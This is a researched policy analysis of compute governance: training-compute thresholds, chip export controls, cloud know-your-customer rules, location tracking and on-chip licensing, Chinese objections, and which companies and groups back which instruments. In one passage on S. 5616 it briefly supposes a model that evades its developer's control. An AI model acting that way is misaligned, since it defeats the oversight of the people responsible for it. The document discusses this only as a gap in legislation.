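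The disclosure also makes a treaty harder to enforce, as backslashN argues. A 100-day training run of 10^25 operations needs only about 2,900 H100s, well below the 10,000-H100 cluster that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find.

Training compute could again become a better guide to which models are dangerous if companies return to much larger pre-training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 strengthened doubts about scaling, but argues that the race to build bigger models isn't over.

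Outsiders can't currently measure how well training compute predicts what the newest models can do. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that researchers have no compute estimate for half the models on Our World in Data's chart, and that the estimates they do have can be off by a factor of up to 30. Almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a crude estimate. Ritchie wants companies to publish the figures, which they already know. Mandatory reporting would give officials the same figures, along with test results to compare them with, so it would be useful even to a government that doubted whether a compute threshold picks out the dangerous models.

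### What a 13-fold fall in price measures

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to get each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over the past three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

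This is the price of running a model, which can fall without any change in how much training an ability takes. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers both lower it. A developer can also cut a model's parameters to a tenth and train it on ten times as much text, which keeps the training compute the same but makes each token cost about a tenth as much to produce. It would therefore be a mistake to use 13 as r in the formula above and conclude that a model drops from 10^27 to 10^26 in eleven months.

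The rate also varies widely. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about 3.2-fold a year on another.

The falling price still matters for safety. If a dangerous ability costs $1 million to use today and its price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost under $6,000 in two years. A training threshold may warn the government when someone first builds a model with that ability, but it does not limit the growing number of people who can afford to run it.

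### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They would apply the rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, however much compute went into any one model. The rules would cover the company's overall operations, including its security and what it does with unreleased models.

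Ball had already argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that thresholds give developers another incentive to find ways of using less compute. In the same newsletter, Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* called them fine for the "contingent and transitory need" of getting a few leading companies to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs.

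A spending test deals well with the changes that critics describe. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI is covered whether the money goes to pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference, and whether it builds one large model or twenty smaller ones. It can't avoid coverage by stopping a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act has spending tiers, but they apply only to developers that have already crossed 10^26 operations. A company could spend $20 billion without a run above that threshold and have no obligations to the government under the bill.

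Spending is also a crude sign of danger. A company might spend a billion dollars on AI for sorting parcels, while a small group could download a powerful model for free and remove its safeguards. The California report calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current AI landscape, though a test of spending on advanced AI is more specific than one based on a company's size. Companies could also relabel costs or shift them between subsidiaries, which is why the FRONTIER Act adds up the spending of affiliated companies.

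Company-based rules suit domestic law, where officials can demand accounts and punish false ones. They would work less well between rival states. An American inspector has little chance of auditing the research budget of a Chinese company with ties to the army, but might be able to count the chips in its data centre.

Performance is another possible trigger. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition would cover an efficient small model as well as a large one, but only after someone had built and tested it.

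### If the critics are right

If training compute no longer picked out the dangerous models, reporting duties would still work with a different trigger. The main problem would be dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, so lawmakers could lower it, add a separate spending test, or do both. Duties that impose heavy burdens based on compute alone, such as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on release, would be harder to justify.

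Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap most. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 10^23 within two years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Around 30 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 100 days, and nobody expects to find every cluster of 30 chips. Someone could still support a cap to slow AI development. That argument needs only the weaker premise that developers make faster progress with more compute, which most critics of thresholds accept.

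Export controls rest on the same weaker premise, and the growing use of compute for inference strengthens the case for them. If a model gives better answers with more compute, a rival short of chips is at a disadvantage every time it uses the model, even if it copied the model or trained it cheaply. But controls designed around training would need to change, for instance by giving more weight to a chip's memory.

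Customer checks under the November rule would be unaffected, because the rule is based on the capacity of the chips, regardless of how the customer uses them. Location checks would also be unaffected. The effect on on-chip licences would depend on the rule they enforced. Petrie's simple meter runs down during both training and inference, but a guarantee processor that required approval only above 10^25 training operations would miss the same efficient models as a law with that threshold.

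## Whom the rules bind and who can refuse

Two people can agree about how well training compute predicts danger and still want different rules, because they are afraid of different people. Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to three questions:

- Does the rule restrain foreign rivals or a country's own companies?
- Does it let someone see what is happening, or does it let someone refuse?
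- Is that someone a company, a state or an international body?

The policies differ in what happens if the people in charge do nothing. A chip that needs a licence, for example, stops working unless an official renews the licence, so a backlog or a diplomatic quarrel can have the same effect as a refusal.

| Policy | Whom it mainly restrains | Who sees or decides | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
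| Reporting threshold | Developers at home, or selling there | A state sees | The training run goes ahead |
| Export controls | Foreign buyers, and companies that want to sell to them | A state decides | The chips stay at home |
| Cloud KYC rules | Foreign customers | A company sees; a state decides if the rental needs a licence | The rental goes ahead, unless it needs a licence |
| Location verification | Foreign owners of American chips | A company sees and tells a state about suspicious cases | The chip keeps running |
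| On-chip licensing | Everyone who runs the chip | A state, a chipmaker or a group of states decides | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| MIRI's treaty | Developers in every member country | Two states decide together | The run does not start |

Powers to refuse can also differ in whether they depend on a finding about a particular model. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act does, but under on-chip licensing a chip's owner needs fresh permission even if nobody has found anything wrong.

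Leaving the checks to companies keeps information away from officials, but the companies may not want to find violations. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defends a bill that would leave location data with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

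### China summons Nvidia

In July 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of selling chips that Americans might be able to control. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips could contain backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to gain access, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risks in its H20 chip and hand over documents. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

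Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. The regulator mentioned that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips and that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature, but it did not describe any particular flaw in the H20. It inferred from what some Americans wanted and thought possible that Nvidia might already have built such features.

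A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal security review would have been much more serious. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

Nvidia denied the accusation the same evening. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also rejects American proposals to build such functions in. Reber argues that a switch an outsider can operate is a weakness that hackers will eventually find. His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 and that gave the government a way to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws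 in it, and the government abandoned it. Reber compares a hard-wired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, but he accepts monitoring software that the owner controls.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities were meanwhile sending companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. A government that wanted more customers for Huawei would have sent much the same notices, so they don't show that officials believed in the backdoor.

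### Does tracking lead to shutdown?

The Chinese regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together, and many American critics also expect tracking to lead to remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location ping can't disable a chip, even one moved to another country. It also rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip, which needed new hardware, could expose private messages and relied on secret algorithms. Location software can be added with just an update and has no access to the owner's data.

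This is a good answer about pings, but a tracking system and a shutdown system would both need a way to identify each chip and a record of who should have it. A shutdown system would also need something on the chip that can stop it, which could be added to existing chips through new firmware, as in Petrie's design. Nvidia could write such firmware today without a tracking law, though owners might refuse to install it. Tracking would mainly help someone who wanted to stop only the chips in a particular country, because they would know which chips those were.

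The argument therefore works only if tracking makes shutdown more likely, and that depends on politics. Tracking could make shutdown less likely if location checks find few missing chips, because Congress would then have less reason to demand locks. If the checks find 50,000 missing chips and BIS can't recover any of them, the demand for locks will grow.

The record in Congress on disabling chips is mixed. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a lawmaker's 2025 proposal that combined location checks with limits on whether a chip will start. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carried a report that the Chip Security Act, as first introduced, left room for kill switches later. The House committee then added a clause against them. But Representative Foster's planned bill on GPU licences shows that some supporters of tracking want to go further, and critics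 are right to take that seriously.

Tracking has already become less voluntary. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to make its location software an optional update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Less than a year later Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring tool. The tool still doesn't give Nvidia a kill switch, but Reber's phrase "controlled by the user" is hard to apply to software that the user has to run.

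### What a legal ban is worth

Supporters of tracking say that the law can forbid shutdown, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars officials and courts from reading the act as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Commerce Department therefore could not use this act to demand such a mechanism, but a chipmaker could still add one, and a later Congress could require one.

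Even a complete ban would protect owners much better before the locks exist than afterwards. If Congress repealed a ban while no chip had a lock, companies would still need to design one and replace the chips in use, which takes five and a half to eight years on the timetable Ansari cites. Owners would have time to object or to buy from someone else. If the chips already had locks and the ban only forbade officials to use them, repeal could take effect as soon as somebody sent the command or stopped renewing licences.

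A ban therefore works well alongside location software, which needs no new hardware, but is a poor safeguard for on-chip licensing, which depends on the lock. Supporters of licensing also need technical limits, such as chips that accept a licence only if several regulators have signed it.

The security risks also depend on the type of lock. With a kill switch that acts on command, someone who steals the key can stop other people's chips. With a licence that expires, a thief can only keep chips running after they should have stopped, but an attack on the licensing office is more dangerous. If licences last 29 days and renewal dates are evenly spread, half of all licensed chips would stop within about two weeks of the office going offline. Reber's warning about single points of failure applies to both designs.

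None of this would do much to reassure Beijing, because an American statute is a promise by a government that China distrusts, and Congress can change it without China's consent.

### Favouring friends

Anyone who can refuse access to compute can also make exceptions. Ansari lists several ways that officials and companies could abuse central control over compute: large AI companies could influence the regulator and use it to keep out competitors, officials could hold back academic and open-source research, and authoritarian governments could use the controls against their own people. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse even a register of chips. A register only gives officials information, but they can use that information to identify whom to pressure.

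Nvidia's H20 chip is an example of an exception. The Trump administration first called sales of the chip a "loophole", then gave Nvidia a waiver in July 2025 after intense personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to CPO Magazine. The lobbying may not have been decisive, because officials also argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But few other companies could have had someone argue their case to the president.

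Foreign owners have even less influence. Ansari thinks many states will find it unacceptable for another country to be able to disable their chips, and considers this objection political rather than technical. Countries with little computing power of their own would have almost no say in how others used such controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

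Some designers would divide the power by requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. Nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail, but a rough calculation shows the difficulty of requiring unanimity. Suppose each government wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and wrongly approves 5% of improper ones, independently of the others. If two governments must both approve, they block about 10% of harmless requests and let through one improper request in 400. If ten must all approve, they block 40% of harmless requests. A simple majority of ten would almost never block a harmless request or approve an improper one.

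Majority voting does this well only because the calculation assumes the ten governments vote independently. If six of them usually vote with Washington, Washington decides the outcome. MIRI's rule avoids this problem by requiring two rivals to both agree.

Supporters of state control can reply that power over compute is already concentrated, since five American companies own about 71% of it and nobody elected them. This is a strong reason to make those companies report and submit to inspection, but a weaker reason to put a lock on everyone's chips, because a lock would add a second concentration of power without removing the first.

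### How firmly Washington holds to its rules

A licensing system also needs an authority whose policy lasts, and American compute policy has not lasted well. The Trump administration cancelled President Biden's reporting order and his worldwide chip quotas, though the change of president explains those reversals.

It doesn't explain the H20, which the same administration restricted and then, within a few months, released in return for a share of the revenue. In June 2026, Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the administration had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. An interagency committee had approved the additions the year before, but the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. It tightened policy again in October,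 when it ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and in November, when BIS issued its rule on rented chips.

Frequent rule changes would do more damage under on-chip licensing. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, the H20s already in China kept working, because the government controlled only the sale. If those chips had needed a new licence every 29 days, Washington could have stopped all of them by the end of May and started them again in July. A buyer who expects this has good reason to choose a slower chip without on-chip licensing.

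The reversals also matter to people who hope to trade access to chips for an agreement on AI. The H20 deal and the delayed blacklist suggest that Washington will bargain over its controls. But it wanted revenue and calmer relations with Beijing in return, and neither limits what anyone does with AI. Beijing also couldn't be sure how long an American promise in a treaty would last, which is one reason to prefer a treaty that lets each side check the other's compliance.

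### What the Chinese government says

China says no country should decide what technology another may have. It set out this view in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published for a United Nations meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026. The ministry complains that global digital supply chains have been "deliberately severed". The paper's central principle is "digital sovereignty", which gives each state the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, according to the official summary in Xinhua's *中国发布《中国关于数智时代全球网络治理的立场文件》* (2026). The summary adds that nobody should force states to take sides. The paper also rejects both "small-circle governance" and rules imposed by one country on others, in a passage quoted in the Henan Provincial Government's *China's cyber governance stance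 hailed* (2026).

China has also started its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping announced it in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). It had 29 founding signatories, and a month later it had 38 members. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) adds that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

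Chinese officials apply the same principle to American chip rules. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of one country's law against people in another). He said it went against understandings the two governments had reached (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

In September, Guo said that China was willing to continue talks on AI with the US government, though it wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

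All of these objections are to one country withholding things from another. They don't show whether Beijing would accept a limit on compute that also bound American companies. A treaty that put foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would be hard to reconcile with digital sovereignty, but a state can agree to inspections, as members of the nuclear agency do. Digital sovereignty also protects the choices of states, not companies, as the official advice against the H20 showed.

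### Do export controls make a treaty harder?

An agreement to limit compute requires officials to know roughly how many advanced chips exist and where they are. This is much easier while nearly all of them come from one manufacturer in Taiwan. If China made large numbers of its own chips, the Chinese government would hold the only complete records of their production, and the chips would not contain American locks.

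Critics of export controls think the controls are bringing that day closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which wants stricter enforcement, partly agrees. Arguing for tracking in place of broad bans, it writes that each restriction speeds up China's efforts to make its own chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by encouraging the rival to innovate, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. The model does not show whether the present controls are strict enough to backfire. The dispute over the H20 suggests that tracking could have a similar effect, since Chinese officials used a proposal for it as an argument against American chips.

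Supporters answer that the controls preserve what a treaty would need, because limits on chipmaking machines help keep production concentrated and limits on chips give Washington something to offer. Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, calls the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips and thinks Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". But Ansari also cites work that finds Chinese chips already close to recent Western designs.

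A ban on chips may speed up China's chip industry by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines may slow it down by making those customers harder to serve. Nobody has shown whether the combined effect is to speed it up or slow it down, and this could determine whether secure on-chip locks are ready in time. Suppose that, without controls, China could make enough advanced chips to escape a treaty by 2034. The locks might be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the two bans together bring China's date forward to the start of 2032, the locks will be too late on any of these estimates. If they push it back to 2036, the locks will be in time on all of them.

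Someone who mainly wants a treaty could therefore favour selling China chips but not the machines that make them. Chinese developers would then keep buying from the concentrated supply chain for longer. But this would give up much of the lead that other supporters of export controls want, and China could use the extra compute for the training runs that a treaty would forbid.

Some observations would help to settle the argument.

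| What to watch | Controls are defeating a treaty if | Controls are helping a treaty if |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip production | It speeds up after Washington tightens the rules and slows when sales resume | It grows at much the same rate whatever Washington does, and a shortage of machines holds it back |
| Large Chinese training runs | They move to Chinese chips | They still depend on American chips that developers buy, rent or smuggle |
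| Government talks on AI | Beijing breaks them off because of a new control | Beijing offers limits or inspections in return for access to chips |

The talks have survived so far. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that on 20 October 2026 China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington lift its restrictions on Chinese AI companies and, in the same statement, asked it to "make good use" of the AI dialogue. In response to the November rule, the foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" but, in Xinhua's account, did not threaten to end the dialogue. This counts against the critics' strongest claim, that controls make cooperation impossible. But Beijing has not publicly offered any limit on AI in exchange for chips, so the bargaining power that supporters describe is still untested.

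Beijing's advice against buying the H20 is another reason to doubt that bargaining power. Offering chips that the Chinese government doesn't want its companies to buy would do little to persuade it to sign a treaty.

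## Which supporters accept which instruments

Most supporters of compute governance have taken a public position on only two or three of its instruments. Their bills, letters and testimony show broad American support for keeping advanced chips from China, and narrower support for imposing obligations on American developers. Compute limits and chips that need permission to run are still mainly proposals by researchers and campaigners.

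A document is evidence of a group's views only on the instruments it covers. A group that endorses the Chip Security Act wants officials to know where chips are, but it may have written nothing about reporting thresholds and could favour or oppose them.

### Companies

Anthropic has supported both export controls on chips and domestic obligations for AI developers. In March 2025 it asked the White House to tighten export controls and to oversee national-security tests of AI models (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). That spring it also backed President Biden's worldwide chip quotas, which the Trump administration was about to withdraw, and asked for more enforcement funding, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations*. In September 2025 it endorsed California's reporting law, SB 53.

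A year later Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an ITI spokesperson says Anthropic objected to the members' "broad consensus position" that the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security acts should stay out of the defence bill. This is ITI's account, but a company loses some influence by leaving a trade group, so the departure is probably better evidence of support than another signature on a letter.

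OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all belong to ITI. Membership is weak evidence of any one company's view, because a trade group can reach a consensus while some members disagree or don't much care. OpenAI's own statements cover other instruments. In May 2023 its leaders suggested that an international authority should eventually inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or compute. In March 2025 the company asked the Trump administration to keep Biden's three groups of countries but let more countries buy chips freely.

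Microsoft's emphasis has changed. In 2023 it proposed licensing data centres and checking their customers. In February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to drop the chip quotas, which would have limited the data centres it could build abroad. That November it backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers, including Microsoft, first claim on advanced chips. These positions are compatible because each concerns a different rule, but the later two suit a large buyer of chips.

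Nvidia called Biden's quotas "unprecedented and misguided", according to Maginative, and Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reports that Jensen Huang described American chip restrictions as a "failure". Huang's written testimony of December 2026 is milder. He took no position on the three chip bills and told senators that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose. He also said that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Yet Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which had the same aim. Huang may have changed his mind, or he may accept the principle but oppose making it law.

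### Advocacy groups and officials

Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote to House Republican leaders in support of all three chip bills. Semafor, which first published the letter, reported that the White House opposed the bills. On its page about the letter, American Compass points to gaps in the controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment. Heritage Action expects the bills to strengthen export controls while supporting trusted allies, according to The Daily Signal's *Heritage Action Joins Letter Urging AI Protections Against China*. It also backs location tracking on its campaign page, *Stop Giving China Our AI Chips*.

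Heritage Action is the lobbying partner of the Heritage Foundation, a separate organisation and think tank. The foundation published Dorsey (2026), *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary by one of its analysts at the time. Dorsey wants the government to make tracking compulsory, since Nvidia already offers an optional version. The commentary is evidence of one analyst's view, and of the foundation's willingness to publish it.

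FDD Action endorsed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and the Remote Access Security Act in June. In the first endorsement, FDD Action (2026) cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI policy, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If McGuire is right, each smuggled chip will become more valuable to a Chinese buyer. McGuire also signed the February 2026 letter on cloud access that ARI published, as did ARI's head, Brad Carson, and the leaders of two other groups that work on AI risk.

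The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports location checks if they work "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes", and it endorsed the Chip Security Act on the grounds that they can. In its reply to critics, the fund says it supports the bill because it agrees with Nvidia's slogan against backdoors and kill switches. The fund has also supported rules for American developers, co-sponsoring California's SB 1047 in 2024.

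The Trump administration's view of location checks is harder to establish. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told officials to explore them, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points out. The next month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that people were discussing software and physical changes to chips, according to Tom's Hardware. But an administration can want the technology and still oppose a law that forces it to mandate the checks. A year later the White House had stated no public view on the three bills, according to *Tech* (2026), an article on Sen. Jim Banks's website. Semafor's report of opposition doesn't show whether officials objected more to the tracking itself or to one of the other two bills.

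### The positions side by side

In the table, "endorsed" means the supporter asked for an instrument or wrote it into a rule or bill, and "conditional" means it accepted only some forms of it. "None found" means a search found no statement, and a dash means the research didn't cover the question, so neither indicates opposition.

| Supporter | Reporting threshold | Export controls | Cloud checks | Location verification | On-chip licensing | Compute cap |
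|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Endorsed: Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Endorsed: rules of 2022 to 2025 | Endorsed: draft rule, 2024 | — | — | For other countries only: chip quotas, 2025 |
| Trump administration | Opposed Biden's version: revocation, 2025 | Conditional: H200 rule, 2026 | Endorsed for foreign customers: order of 2021, rule of 2026 | Mixed: action plan, 2025; opposition to the bill, in Semafor | — | — |
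| FRONTIER Act sponsors | Endorsed: the bill, 2026 | None found | None found | None found | — | — |
| Chip Security Act sponsors | None found | Endorsed: the bill, 2025 | Endorsed by five of nine: cloud bills, 2025 and 2026 | Endorsed: the bill, 2025 | One sponsor, Foster, plans a bill | — |
| Anthropic | Endorsed: support for SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed: request to the White House, 2025, in Jones | None found | Endorsed: exit from ITI, 2026, in Axios | — | — |
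| OpenAI | Conditional: leaders' post on future systems, 2023 | Conditional: request to the White House, 2025 | — | — | — | — |
| Microsoft | — | Conditional: statements on quotas and the GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Endorsed: blueprint, 2023 | — | — | — |
| Nvidia | None found | Opposed the quotas: statement of 2025, in Maginative | Endorsed a law on remote access: statement, November 2026 | Conditional: its own tool, with no endorsement of a mandate, in Huang, 2026 | Opposed: Reber's post, 2025 | — |
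| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Endorsed: sponsorship of SB 1047, 2024 | Conditional: tracking in place of broad bans, in its case for the bill | None found | Conditional: no kill switches, in its endorsement | Opposed kill switches: reply to critics | — |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | None found | Endorsed: joint letter, 2026 | Endorsed: same letter | None found | — | — |
| Heritage Foundation and Heritage Action | None found | Endorsed by Heritage Action: joint letter, in Semafor | None found | Endorsed by Heritage Action and by one foundation analyst, Dorsey, 2026 | — | — |
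| FDD Action | None found | Endorsed: both endorsements, 2026 | Endorsed: June 2026 | Endorsed: March 2026 | — | — |
| Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Conditional, for light duties: Heim and Koessler, 2024 | — | Endorsed above a high threshold: Egan and Heim, 2023 | — | — | — |
| IAPS | — | — | Conditional: brief on the two cloud bills | Conditional: report on location checks | — | — |
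| CSET researchers | — | — | — | Conditional: *Tracking AI Chips*, 2026 | — | — |
| MIRI researchers | Stricter: approval above 10^22 operations, draft treaty, 2025 | — | — | Stricter: monitored facilities, same treaty | Conditional: once it is secure, same treaty | Endorsed: 10^24 operations, same treaty |
| Pause campaigners | — | — | — | — | — | Endorsed: *Toward a Global Regime*, 2025 |
| Vitalik Buterin | — | — | — | — | Conditional: the same signatures for every chip, 2025 | Conditional: one to two years in an emergency, 2025 |

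The last rows are based on documents by a few people. Four people at MIRI wrote the draft treaty, and *Toward a Global Regime* presents the views of the campaigners who wrote it. Others at MIRI, or members of groups such as PauseAI, may not accept the same instruments.

Biden's quotas appear in the last column because they limited how much computing power most countries could buy. Anthropic supported them, but they did not limit any company in the United States. MIRI's cap would stop Anthropic's own training runs, so a company could easily want the quotas but not the cap.

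### Chips abroad and duties at home

The Trump administration has the clearest record of restricting chip exports without imposing duties on American developers. It ended reporting by those developers in its first days, and it has since loosened the limits on chip sales to China but kept some of them. Heritage Action and FDD Action support the chip bills, but their documents don't oppose a reporting duty. Those documents are about China, so they would not be expected to discuss what American laboratories should report to the Commerce Department.

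No supporter in the table has backed duties at home and rejected chip controls altogether. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors come closest, but only because they have taken no position on chip controls as a group. None of the six sponsors listed by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte was among the nine original sponsors of the Chip Security Act, who were Tom Cotton in the Senate and the eight House members listed by FDD Action. Five of those nine also sponsored a bill on cloud access: Cotton, Bill Huizenga, John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer.

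One group in Congress champions both chip security and cloud access controls, and another champions the FRONTIER Act. This is probably more a division of labour than a disagreement, since members tend to sponsor bills on the subjects their committees handle. Two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cited American leadership as a reason for it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act with only 22 votes against, so at most a small minority of the members who want domestic oversight can have voted against controlling access from abroad.

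Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund back both kinds of rule. Elizabeth Warren does too, at least in outline. According to Hendrix, she told the banking committee that she would fight in the next Congress to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. She didn't name an instrument, so her promise could lead to a reporting duty, a ban on certain models or something unrelated to compute.

### Location checks without a lock

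The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports location checks but wouldn't support a bill that combined them with remote shutdown. Nvidia also opposes remote shutdown. It uses location software itself, but it and the Fund disagree about whether Congress should require location tracking. By contrast, Representative Foster, who led the Chip Security Act in the House with Huizenga, wants to follow that bill with a licence requirement for operating advanced GPUs.

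Foster and the fund can both support the Chip Security Act because its text does not include the lock. If Foster introduces the new bill, the fund would have to oppose it or explain why an expiring licence is acceptable when a kill switch is not. That explanation would be awkward, because the clause the fund quotes to defend the act is broad enough to cover both.

### One bill with several instruments

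In December 2024, five senators tried to put several of these instruments into one law. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) with Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with $50 million in funding.

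The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were available to people in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or hacking. Their developers would have had to follow federal standards for red-teaming and for protecting model weights. Before releasing a model, they would also have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results.

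The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days. It would have assessed how much the model added to what a person could do without such a model to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. If the developer hadn't reduced the added risk enough, the head of the office could have banned the release. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day.

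The bill required developers to submit notice and test results before release. It set no waiting period, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The office could refuse a release, but if it did nothing, the developer could go ahead. In this respect the bill was closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders than to MIRI's treaty, under which a training run can't start without permission.

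S. 5616 also contained a know-your-customer rule for sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers. They would have had to record each foreign customer's name, internet address and beneficial owner, and where the customer would use the product, and to report customers who might threaten national security. The bill had no exemption for small customers, so even a foreigner renting a single server would have been checked. It did require standards for protecting customers' privacy.

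Biden's 2023 order would have required data centre owners to report any site with a capacity of about 100,000 H100s or more. If an American developer trained a model on its own 29,000 H100s for 110 days at 40% of peak speed, the run would total about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for the model to fall under the reporting requirement. But at the usual 16-bit speed, the site would have less than a third of the capacity that required a report from its owner. The office would have learned about the developer through the report on its model, but might never have learned about the site.

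Under the bill, a seller shipping the same chips to Malaysia would have recorded Malaysia as the place of use, and nobody would have checked that location afterwards. The bill took its list of chips from the export rules but added no export limit, on-chip licence or cap.

The five senators agreed on a reporting threshold, customer checks and a power to block dangerous releases. They also agreed that the office they proposed could not require tests for anything beyond the five named dangers. A model that evaded its developer's control would therefore have been outside the evaluation unless it also added to one of those threats. The only provision for other dangers was a study every two years. Someone whose main fear is loss of control would have gained little beyond better security for model weights and an office with technical staff.

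The Senate never voted on S. 5616, which lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. Sponsors have since introduced its main parts separately. The FRONTIER Act covers developers' duties, and the cloud bills cover foreign access to rented chips. Separate bills make it easier to see who supports which policy, because a senator who cared only about foreign access could have signed on to S. 5616 and put up with the rest.

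### What polls have asked

The best recent polling on chip export controls comes from the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted in the days after the November elections. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents favoured strict US limits on selling China the best American AI chips and 36% opposed them.

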